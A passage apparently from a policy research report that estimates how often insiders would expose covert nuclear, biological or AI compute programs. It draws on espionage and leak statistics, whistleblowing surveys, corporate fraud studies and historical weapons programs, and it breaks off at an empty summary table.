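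Screening needs people too. Wellerstein notes that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month for name checks as part of its military vetting. The clerks who did the checking worked outside the project, so a count of the project's own workers misses them. One of his readers wanted to include suppliers, housekeepers and house builders as well, and thought a case could be made for 10 percent of the American workforce. For estimating exposure, it makes sense to count only people who could recognise the program, however much others contributed to it. Nearly all of the groups the reader would add have a witting share close to zero.

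The share of workers who know a secret program's purpose can rise suddenly. When the United States bombed Hiroshima, several hundred thousand former employees learned from the news what they had been working on. Five days later, the government published an official history, the Smyth Report, partly to stem disclosures by journalists and former staff. A news story about a treaty or a similar plant abroad could likewise help a covert program's former workers piece together what they saw.

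A Hanford carpenter who knew nothing about the bomb could still have told a foreign inspectorate about an enormous guarded site in the desert that the government kept off the map. Under a modern treaty, that would have been enough to justify a visit. When the site itself is strange, counting only the people who know a program's purpose underestimates how many could expose it.

### A small centrifuge plant

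The wartime plant at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pushing uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, employed some 12,000 people at its peak. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that does the same job, has since put enrichment within reach of nearly every state. In a comparison of the two methods that Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp wrote that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

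Suppose a centrifuge plant takes 50 people and five years, or 250 person-years. In a crew this small, nearly everyone is likely to know what the plant is for. Oak Ridge's 12,000 people would work 60,000 person-years over the same period, of which 2,400 would be witting (worked by people who know the purpose) if 4 percent of the staff knew. The centrifuge plant has 240 times fewer workers but only about ten times fewer witting person-years. At a rate of one report per 10,000 witting person-years, the five-year chance of a report is 2.5 percent for the small plant and 21 percent for the large one. Shrinking a program reduces its exposure, but by less than the fall in headcount suggests, because it is harder to hide the purpose from a small crew.

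Some evidence suggests that Kemp's figure is realistic. The American Atomic Energy Commission paid a contractor, Union Carbide, to find out how hard centrifuges would be for other countries to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that a team of no more than 15 people made all the components in-house and had a working chain of centrifuges within 15 months, which is less than 20 person-years of work. But the team belonged to a large and experienced company, and it could draw on a design that the engineer Gernot Zippe had brought from the Soviet program. It also didn't have to build a full plant, find uranium in secret or make a weapon.

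Published staffing figures for national programs are rare. Australia's centrifuge program began with two engineers and had three to six researchers for its first three years. For Brazil's early program, the former science secretary José Goldemberg estimated a staff of about ten, and Orpet Peixoto, who had worked on it, estimated 15 to 20. The Brazilian program later employed 100 to 150 people. For most other countries, scholars who have tried to compare the programs lack staff numbers. The Australian and Brazilian figures mostly cover research, so they are a poor guide to how many guards, drivers and officials a hidden production plant would need.

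The chance of exposure depends on how long a program runs as well as how many people it needs. In 1960, Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country would need about five years to reach weapons-grade uranium by centrifuge, and a country with little industry about eight. The same 50 people would therefore work 250 person-years in the industrial country and 400 in the other. The less industrial country would also need foreign advisers, who would be insiders able to leave the country.

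A whole weapons program takes far more labor than an enrichment plant. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) models a covert effort as a network of about 200 tasks, each with its own time and labor requirements. With up to 26,000 person-months of professional, skilled and unskilled work available, the modelled government could finish a first small batch of weapons in 338 weeks. Using all of that labor would mean about 2,170 person-years, or an average of 333 people for six and a half years. These figures are upper limits, because the model didn't have to use all the labor available. Harney and colleagues also warned that individual cost estimates might be off by a factor of two.

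Melman's hidden missile force needed at least 40,000 person-years, almost twenty times as many. His argument that large evasions take a lot of people still holds, but a state can make a few bombs with centrifuges without a large evasion. Satellites are little help in finding a small centrifuge plant. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a technical study of other ways to find one, estimates that such a plant uses about 200 kilowatts of power and has about 500 square metres of floor area.

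### A hidden AI compute program

A government that wanted to break an agreement on AI would need chips, a building with power and cooling, technicians to keep the machines running, and researchers to use them. The next table gives an illustrative headcount for a program with about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The staffing levels are assumptions, and readers with better ones can replace them line by line.

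| Job | Posts | Years | Person-years | Witting share | Witting person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or diverting chips | 30 | 2 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Building and powering the site | 400 | 1 | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Running the data center | 50 | 3 | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Research and engineering | 150 | 3 | 450 | 100% | 450 |
| Security | 40 | 4 | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Oversight | 10 | 4 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
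| Total | | | 1,260 | | 598 |

Chip buyers are hard to keep ignorant if the purchase itself is illegal. A buyer who sets up a shell company to evade export controls knows that something is wrong, though he may think it is ordinary smuggling. The freight company that moves the crates knows less. A government could avoid most of this buying and shipping by diverting chips from a data center it has already declared, which would also remove the need for a building site.

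Construction takes many people but reveals very little to them, because the work on a hidden site is much the same as on a legal one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how the largest data centers look from above, with big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and cautions that smaller ones might sit inside existing buildings. Ten thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw very roughly 15 megawatts. A program of this size could therefore move into an old factory, where it might need only a few dozen electricians and fitters instead of the 400 builders.

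The technicians have the best cover story because it is almost true. They replace failed drives and check cooling pumps, and that work is the same whether or not the government has declared the building. An operator who handles uranium in the enrichment plant, by contrast, has some reason to suspect that the fertilizer company is a front. I therefore assume that only a fifth of the technicians are witting.

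A treaty could raise that share by requiring every government to publish a list of its declared data centers, so that any technician could check whether their own workplace was on it. If all the technicians became witting as a result, the program would have 120 more witting person-years, an increase of one fifth.

Researchers account for about a third of the person-years in the table but three quarters of the witting ones, because people who plan and run a large training job know how large it is. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory would not require direct access to the full model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Restricting access to the weights makes the model harder to steal, but a researcher who never touches them may still know that the project exists and breaks the agreement. Security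 rules can also add insiders. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks.

### Automated research

So many of the people who know about a secret program are researchers that AI systems that do research could reduce the total faster than any other change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities.

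Both companies measured and reported their own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside test from July 2026 was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Even taken at face value, 26 percent would not change the headcount much. If the hidden program could drop 26 percent of its researchers, 111 would remain, and the total would fall from 598 witting person-years to 481. If AI systems replaced 90 percent of the researchers, 15 would remain and the total would fall to 193. Chip buyers, technicians, guards and officials would account for 148 of those 193 person-years, a number that doesn't depend on who does the research.

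An AI system that leads a piece of work also does not necessarily replace the person who used to do it. A company in open competition may keep all its researchers and do more research. A covert program has a stronger reason to employ fewer people, but it may find automation harder to use. It would have to run the AI systems on its own hidden chips, which would leave fewer for training, and it might not have access to the best models. A government that hid the program inside a leading AI company would have better access to models and less need to recruit.

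The timing of the switch to AI systems also matters. A program that starts with 150 researchers and replaces 135 of them after two years has 135 former insiders, some of them resentful, who remember what they worked on. If the program uses AI systems for those jobs from the beginning, it never has to tell those 135 people about its work.

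## How often insiders report: evidence from cleared staff and workplaces

An analyst who has counted a program's witting person-years still needs a rate to multiply them by. The American government keeps some record of the spies and leakers among the millions of people it has cleared to handle secrets, and researchers have asked ordinary employees whether they reported the wrongdoing they saw at work. In a given year, about one cleared American in a million becomes a known spy, while more than half of the employees who notice misconduct say they reported it. For a program with 120 witting insiders, the implied wait for a first report is about 8,000 years at the spy rate and less than a week at the workplace rate.

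Most of this gap arises because the two figures count different people and different acts. The spy rate is a share of everyone with a clearance, most of whom know of nothing they would want to expose. The workplace rate is a share of only those people who have already seen something wrong, and most of the reports it counts went to a manager.

### Spies with security clearances

The best count of American spies comes from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database of 209 people. The database includes people convicted in court, as well as some who defected, died or made a deal before trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Of the 209, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, meaning they passed controlled information to a foreign government or tried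 to.

Of the 209 people, 138 held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Of the 62 without one, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, often a spouse or friend. So about 138 were insiders who betrayed secrets the government had trusted them with.

The number of person-years is harder to establish because nobody counted the cleared population before 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives an official total of 4.9 million people for October 2012 and an estimate of 3.2 million for 1993 from Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It adds that the total may have been higher at some points in the Cold War, when the standing military was larger. A reasonable guess is an average of 3.5 million over the 69 calendar years from 1947 to 2015, or about 240 million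 person-years.

Some of those people never saw a secret. A person can be eligible for classified information without being in a job that requires it. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, counts 4,243,937 eligible people in October 2019, of whom 2,949,756, or 70 percent, had actual access. Applying that share to the whole period leaves about 168 million person-years, and the rate is:

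138 spies ÷ 168 million person-years ≈ 0.8 in a million per year

The rate falls to about 0.6 in a million if the cleared population averaged 5 million, and rises to about 1.1 in a million if it averaged 2.5 million. "One in a million" is therefore a fair summary of known espionage with either population figure.

The recent population figures have problems too. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee the clearance system in 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by half or more. Many of these statistics concerned how long clearances take, so the audit does not test the 2019 total. Even a 50 percent error in the population would matter much less than the number of uncaught spies.

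### What the spy count leaves out

Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases, some that the government has not made public and others that it has not discovered. Some of her own cases took decades to become public. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades before the FBI arrested them in 2009. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. Fifty-six of the 209 spied for five years or more, so the count for recent decades is likely to grow as investigators find people who are still spying.

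The true rate must be higher than one in a million, but we can't tell from the database how much higher. If investigators found one spy in three, the rate would still be only about 2.5 in a million, and if they found one in ten, about 8 in a million.

There is also an error in the other direction, because the authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on. Those 54 did not expose a program, and leaving them out lowers the rate by about a quarter.

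A rate based on spies appears to depend more on insiders' willingness than on foreign recruiters' efforts. Of the 207 spies in the database whose start Herbig could determine, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. However, many of the volunteers wanted money, and a treaty inspectorate might not pay.

The rate also rises with access. Of the 138 cleared spies, 95 held a Top Secret clearance, but only a third of the people eligible in 2019 were cleared to that level. If the mix was similar in earlier decades, Top Secret holders were more than four times as likely to spy as people with lower clearances. They may have had more chances, or more to sell. An average over all cleared staff, most of whom know little, hides the higher rate among the smaller number who know a lot and pose the main risk to a secret program.

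The rate also changed over time. Among cleared people, about 1.5 a year began spying between 1947 and 1979, 5 a year in the 1980s, and 1.4 a year from 1990 to 2015. Herbig attributes the jump to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. Growth in the armed forces might also explain some of it. But because the rate changed threefold within one country under roughly the same laws, it is risky to apply any single rate to another country and decade.

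The data also include 12 former insiders, against 138 current ones. They were among the 62 people without clearances. Ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once handled, and two had kept documents to sell. If there were as many living former clearance holders as current ones, the former holders spied at about a twelfth of the current holders' rate. Former holders were probably more numerous, so the true ratio is probably lower. The calculation for the enrichment plant gave former staff the same rate as current staff, so it probably overstated the inspectors' chance of receiving a report. The size of the error is unclear, because a spy's customers want fresh documents, while inspectors could still use a plant's address from someone who left two years ago.

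### Leaks to the press

Spies are a poor match for the engineer who writes to an inspectorate. Leakers are somewhat closer, since they usually want to inform the public. When a US agency believes that someone has disclosed classified information without permission, it can send the Justice Department a "crimes report," or referral. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the yearly totals of these reports for 2009 to 2015 under freedom of information law, and treats them as a rough count of separate leaks.

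Counts of both leak referrals and cleared people are available for eight years. The 2016 referral count comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017), and the 2018 and 2019 counts come from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021). The cleared population was 4.27 million in 2010, about 5.1 million in 2013 and just over 4 million in 2016. All the population figures include everyone eligible for access, whether or not they had it.

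| Year | Leak referrals | People cleared (millions) | Referrals per million cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 2011 | 41 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 46 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 2013 | 55 | 5.1 | 11 |
| 2015 | 18 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 2016 | 37 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 2018 | 88 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 2019 | 71 | 4.2 | 17 |
| All eight years | 389 | 35.7 | 11 |

The pooled rate is 11 in a million per eligible person, or about 16 in a million per person with access. That is roughly 20 times the espionage rate. Grimes's figure of 4 in a million, also per employee, matches the lowest annual rate in the table.

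The number of leaks that agencies refer to the Justice Department was fairly steady for a long time before 2017. Attorney General Janet Reno told senators in 2000 that the department had been receiving roughly 50 reports of media leaks a year, and the average under President Obama was 39. The number jumped to 120 in 2017, the first year of the Trump administration. According to POGO, a Washington watchdog group, many of the referrals under Trump concerned leaks that were months or years old, so the jump does not mean that three times as many people leaked. The count depends on how readily agencies report leaks as well as on how often insiders talk.

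The number of referrals also differs from the number of leakers, because one official may be behind several leaks and one news story may have several sources. Agencies don't refer every leak, either. Herbig mentions tallies of hundreds of leaks a year, many of which came from the government itself, for example to test the reaction to a policy. Leaks that a minister has approved should not count, because they expose nothing the government wanted to hide. The number of unapproved leaks that no agency referred is unknown.

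The referrals show that convictions are a poor measure of how often people leak. *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) gives the FBI's figures for 2005 to 2009. Agencies made 183 referrals (Herbig gives 153). The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, and prosecutors had charged none of them when the bureau reported to Congress. According to The Intercept, the Trump administration made 334 referrals and prosecuted eight people for leaking to the press, about one for every 40 referrals. On those figures, counting only prosecuted leakers would understate the number of referred leaks by a factor of about 40, and it would also miss the leaks that nobody referred.

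The FBI also said it investigated so few because most referrals did not contain enough information. Most often, they failed to identify everyone who had authorized access to what had leaked. This suggests that the government itself often cannot say how many people knew a particular secret. An outside analyst trying to count the people who know about somebody else's program is unlikely to do better.

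Even a small group can leak quickly. In June 2009 the CIA released an analysis of North Korea's nuclear plans to 95 named analysts. A Fox News reporter published details of it the same day, and Stephen Kim, one of the 95, later pleaded guilty. Herbig describes the case only because the secret came out, so it doesn't show how often small groups leak. After another leak, about a bomb plot in Yemen in 2012, the FBI spent a year and conducted 550 interviews without finding a suspect. Investigators then obtained the Associated Press's phone records and found the source, Donald Sachtleben, a contractor in the FBI's own laboratory.

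For a treaty, the motives and contents of these leaks matter more than their number. Three of the seven leakers in Herbig's database disclosed material that troubled them. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI linguist, gave a blogger about 200 pages of wiretap transcripts because he feared that Israel would attack Iran. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer, sent the names of the detainees at Guantanamo Bay to a legal rights group. Chelsea Manning gave military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. By contrast, Kim signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower and told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity." Sachtleben was answering a reporter's questions, and Lawrence Franklin passed information on Iran and Iraq to two lobbyists. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who gave a reporter a colleague's name, later presented himself as a whistleblower on torture, though the name had little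 to do with torture. Perhaps three or four of the seven resemble the insider whom Melman and Rotblat had in mind, but the sample is very small and includes only people whom prosecutors chose to charge.

### What employees say they do

Most cleared staff never come across anything they would call a serious crime. A radio operator with a Secret clearance, for example, knows some frequencies and codes but has no reason to send them to a newspaper. To learn what people do when they know of wrongdoing, researchers have to ask people who have seen it.

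Since 1980, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, has surveyed them about seeing and reporting wrongdoing. In 1992, about 18 percent said that in the past year they had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. About half of those reported it. In the 2010 survey, which some 42,000 employees answered, about 11 percent had seen such activity. Because the question covers waste, a badly run contract would count.

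Surveys of private companies give higher figures. The Ethics Resource Center's 2011 national survey of American workers found that about 45 percent had seen misconduct in the past year and that 65 percent of those had reported it. A 2023 global survey by its successor, the Ethics and Compliance Initiative, covered more than 40 countries and found that about two thirds of employees had seen misconduct and that roughly seven in ten of those had reported it. These surveys define misconduct broadly enough to include abusive behavior and the misuse of company time.

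Very little of this reporting leaves the building. In the 2011 American survey, about 18 percent of those who reported misconduct told someone outside the company at some point, and only about 2 percent went outside without ever telling their employer. Multiplying through, of every 1,000 workers who saw misconduct:

- 650 reported it to somebody
- about 117 of them told an outsider at some point
- about 13 told only outsiders

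A complaint to one's own superior does not count as a report here, so the relevant figure is between 13 and 117 in 1,000, not 650. These figures are self-reported and may be too high, because people probably like to remember having spoken up.

Another reason to prefer the figure of 13 is that employees who report to outsiders have usually reported internally first. That may be sensible in a company, but in a covert program the superior is part of the secret, and an engineer who tells him that the plant breaks a treaty draws the security department's attention. Some people who would eventually have gone outside would never get that far. On the other hand, many employees who complain to a manager stop there once the manager fixes the problem. The head of a secret enrichment plant won't fix it, so an engineer who is still unhappy can only tell outsiders. It is hard to say which effect is larger.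 I would guess the danger of reporting internally is, at least once the security department has punished someone as a warning to others.

### Employees and corporate fraud

Corporate fraud is a better comparison for a weapons program than the misconduct covered by surveys, because it is serious, illegal and deliberately hidden, and the people who run it have a lot to lose. Surveys cover misconduct of every size and rely on people's own accounts of what they did about it.

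*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17 percent of detections, more than auditors (10 percent) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent), although finding fraud is part of the job for both. Insiders are therefore a valuable source, but others exposed about five in six of these cases.

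That study, like Grimes's, could include only secrets that had come out. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated how much fraud stays hidden, using the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and the new auditors, regulators and the press all scrutinized them unusually closely. If these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. Comparing the two groups, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large public companies (range 7 to 14 percent) are committing fraud in any given year. The extra scrutiny presumably missed some fraud too, so a third is more likely to be too high than too low.

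If a third of frauds come out and employees reveal 17 percent of those, as the two studies together suggest, employees reveal roughly 6 percent of all frauds. Turning this into a reporting rate requires a guess at how many people know about a fraud, because neither study counts them. If a fraud lasts two years and 20 employees understand it, they know about it for a total of 40 person-years, and the rate is about 1.5 exposures per 1,000 person-years. If 200 employees understand it, the rate is about 1.5 per 10,000. The figures 20 and 200 are only meant to bracket a plausible number.

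This estimate has a major advantage over the figures for spies and leakers because somebody has tried to measure the hidden cases. Its weakness is that an American employee who reports a fraud may lose her job but has the state on her side, whereas an engineer in a state program would be reporting a violation by the state itself.

### Why the rates differ

The clearance and workplace figures can be compared per million cleared people. If a million cleared employees saw wrongdoing as often as federal staff did in 2010 and responded as private employees did in 2011, 110,000 would see wrongdoing in a year and about 72,000 would report it. About 13,000 would tell an outsider at some point, and about 1,400 would tell only outsiders. By comparison, agencies refer about 11 leaks a year for every million people cleared.

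Counting only reports to outsiders, and dividing by everyone employed, closes much of the gap, but 1,400 is still about 130 times 11, and 13,000 is more than 1,000 times 11. Several things could explain the remaining difference. Most of the waste and petty dishonesty that employees see is not classified, so they can complain about it without leaking anything. Cleared staff also have lawful ways to take a complaint outside their agency. The official who objected to President Trump's 2019 call with the president of Ukraine filed a report that went to Congress, and a disclosure through that channel is not a leak. Some leaks escape notice, and agencies choose not to refer others. Leaking classified information is also a crime, and clearance checks are meant to screen out people likely to commit it.

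Only some of these reasons would still apply in a secret program. The engineer at the hidden enrichment plant can't describe the violation without giving away a state secret, and she may have no lawful channel. She has been vetted and would face the penalties. In these respects she is much closer to a cleared American than to an employee who finds her boss padding his expenses. But she knows about something forbidden, as few cleared Americans do, so both 11 in a million and Grimes's rate per employee are too low for her.

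A worker at the fertilizer factory is also easier to identify than a leaker among millions of cleared people. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) points out that a confidential channel does little to protect a source if an inspection follows soon after the report and only a few employees had access to the information. If inspectors came to the factory soon after a report, its managers would have only 120 people to suspect.

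### A range for witting insiders

To get from the leak rate to a rate for witting insiders, an analyst needs two more numbers: the share of leaks that come from people exposing conduct they think seriously wrong, and the share of cleared staff who know of such conduct in a given year. The rate is then:

*p* = leaks per cleared person × share of leaks that expose wrongdoing ÷ share of staff who know of wrongdoing

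Nobody has measured either share for classified work, so the best that can be done is to try values at both ends.

| Share of leaks that expose wrongdoing | Share of cleared staff who know of serious wrongdoing | Resulting *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 in 7 | 11% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 3 in 7 | 1% | 5 in 10,000 |
| All | 1% | 1 in 900 |

The 11 percent is the Merit Systems Protection Board's figure for illegal or wasteful activity of any kind. It is surely too high for anything as grave as breaking an arms treaty, which suggests that the bottom half of the table is closer to the truth. However, most of the leakers behind these rates ran little risk of being discovered, and someone reporting from a small program would run more.

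A defensible range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per witting insider per year, with 1 in 10,000 as a working middle figure. It applies to people in a country with a free press and ordinary courts. The corporate fraud calculation gives 1.5 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, which covers the upper half of the range and extends slightly beyond it. A higher rate is expected there because corporate insiders do not risk a charge of treason. The known Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project imply a rate of 7 in 10,000, also in the upper half. Neither figure strongly confirms the range, because each rests on a guess about how many people knew.

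The survey rates belong above this range. About 13 in 1,000 employees who saw misconduct reported it only to outsiders. This is not an annual rate, because people mostly decide soon after they find out, and someone who has kept a secret for four years has probably decided to live with it. Spread over a five-year program, the figure comes to about 2.6 in 1,000 a year, among people who broke no law by speaking.

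In the formula, the risk of exposure is the same in a program's fifth year as in its first. If the reporting rate instead falls with time, and most people who are going to report do so within a year or two of learning the secret, the risk is highest while a program is hiring. A government that keeps the same small crew for a decade would then face less risk than its person-years suggest. None of the studies here follows the same people for long enough to test this.

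For the enrichment plant, the range gives a chance of at least one report in five years of:

- 0.6 percent at 1 in 100,000
- 6 percent at 1 in 10,000
- 45 percent at 1 in 1,000

That range is wide, and the American evidence can't narrow it much. Clearance records include too few people who knew of something forbidden, and workplace surveys include too few who would have gone to prison for talking.

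## What past secret weapons programs show

The staff of real secret weapons programs resembled the engineer at the hidden enrichment plant much more closely than cleared Americans or company employees do. We can therefore estimate *p* more directly by dividing the number of staff who made a report by the total person-years that all staff spent knowing the secret. But such programs are rare, and the governments that ran them seldom published staff lists.

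Nine past secret weapons programs have left enough of a record to use. Two were biological, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, and seven were nuclear, in Iraq, Israel, South Africa, Taiwan, Libya, Iran and Syria. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and South Africa joined only in 1991. For these two countries, a witting insider is someone who knew that the work was for a secret bomb. The Manhattan Project is not counted because its known spies served a wartime ally.

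### The Soviet biological program

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids governments to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders had decided shortly before signing to set up a large new program that used genetic engineering. Much of it ran inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover, in addition to five military ones.

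The best source on the program's headcount is Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat had over half of the program's staff, which puts the total below 64,000. The Federation of American Scientists cites other estimates of more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists.

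It is much less clear how many of the program's 40,000 to 60,000 people knew the secret. Depending on clearance, managers told staff that their institute did civilian research or that it worked on defenses against germ weapons. They officially told only those with the top clearance that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance. The same share of the whole program would be roughly 300 to 400 people. But scientists could also infer the purpose from their own experiments. Igor Domaradskij, a senior figure in the program, said that only an infant could have failed to see what the work was for. If he was right, all 9,000 scientists should be counted as knowing.

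Some of those who understood the work may not have known that it was illegal. Former Biopreparat scientists have said that nobody told them about the Biological Weapons Convention, and *Pravda* announced the convention's entry into force without printing the article that bans the weapons. The former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had all sat through KGB briefings claiming that the United States was doing the same thing, and anyone who believed that had less reason to report the program.

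No known insider told the West about the program in its first 17 years. Western governments had a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Davis (1999) explains in *Nuclear blindness* that the hint had little effect because Western governments had closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood the subject after the United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969. Davis adds that a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

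In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain (most accounts say in October, Zilinskas says in March). He revealed a Soviet biological weapons program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments pressed Moscow about it in private. No newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994, as Zilinskas noted in an earlier article. Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, after President Yeltsin had admitted the program existed.

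### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared sites. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the inspection system largely missed this program, which outsiders discovered in 1991. Estimates made after the Gulf War put the program's workforce as high as about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

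Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb, but they did not know how it was enriching uranium. A few weeks after the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer defected to American forces and described calutrons, electromagnetic machines of a 1940s design that Western analysts thought nobody would use again. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying the machines away. The engineer spoke up only after his government had lost the war and the United Nations had ordered it to open its sites.

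Iraq's biological program was far smaller. It started in earnest around 1985, and Iraq kept hiding it after inspectors arrived in 1991. The inspectors used import records to disprove Iraq's denials, because Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium for bacteria that it could not account for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germ agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons industries, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq admitted that it had also put the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and it handed over a huge cache of documents. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks, which later proved correct.

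### The other six nuclear programs

American spy planes photographed the building site at Dimona in Israel in 1958, and by December 1960 the US government had publicly identified a reactor there. American analysts concluded in the 1970s that Israel had the bomb. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona for nine years, gave the London *Sunday Times* his photographs and his account of an underground plutonium plant. He said Dimona employed 2,700 people, 150 of whom could enter the plant. His disclosure confirmed a program that foreign governments already believed existed, and led experts to raise their estimates of its size.

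South Africa's leaders approved a nuclear explosive in 1974. Three years later, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. The weapons site had about 100 staff in the early 1980s and 300 by the end of the decade, officials later said. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and taken them apart. Some accounts suggest that Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until 1983, had told the Soviets about the program, but nobody has shown that he was the source of the discovery.

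Taiwan began work towards a bomb in the late 1960s. American officials had good evidence of it by the mid-1970s and made Taiwan stop in 1977, but it tried again. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* describes the civilian cover story Taiwan gave its second attempt, a plutonium separation plant, while the IAEA was inspecting the reactor that would have supplied it. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was already working for the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington had the project shut down within weeks.

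Libya revived an old nuclear program in 1995 by ordering centrifuges from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer. Alex Bollfrass, who studied declassified intelligence estimates, wrote on the politics site Good Authority that intelligence about the network exposed Libya's program. Some of that intelligence came from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who made parts for the network and has said that he tipped off the CIA. American and British services were also watching the network by other means, and in October 2003 they arranged the search of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons two months later.

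Iran began working on centrifuges in secret in 1985. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about the enrichment site at Natanz. The group credited its own sources inside the country. American officials said they already knew of the site, and some writers believe a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information.

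Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001. By most accounts, Israeli agents discovered it in 2007 by copying photographs from a Syrian official's computer, though some reports instead credit an Iranian general who disappeared in Turkey that year. Israel bombed the site that September, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes one piece of evidence the IAEA used. Syria said it had bought a large quantity of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

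The next table puts the nine together. Where no headcount appears, the calculation further down assumes one from the kind of site.

| Program and start | Headcount and its source | Years to first outside detection | What revealed it | First insider report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
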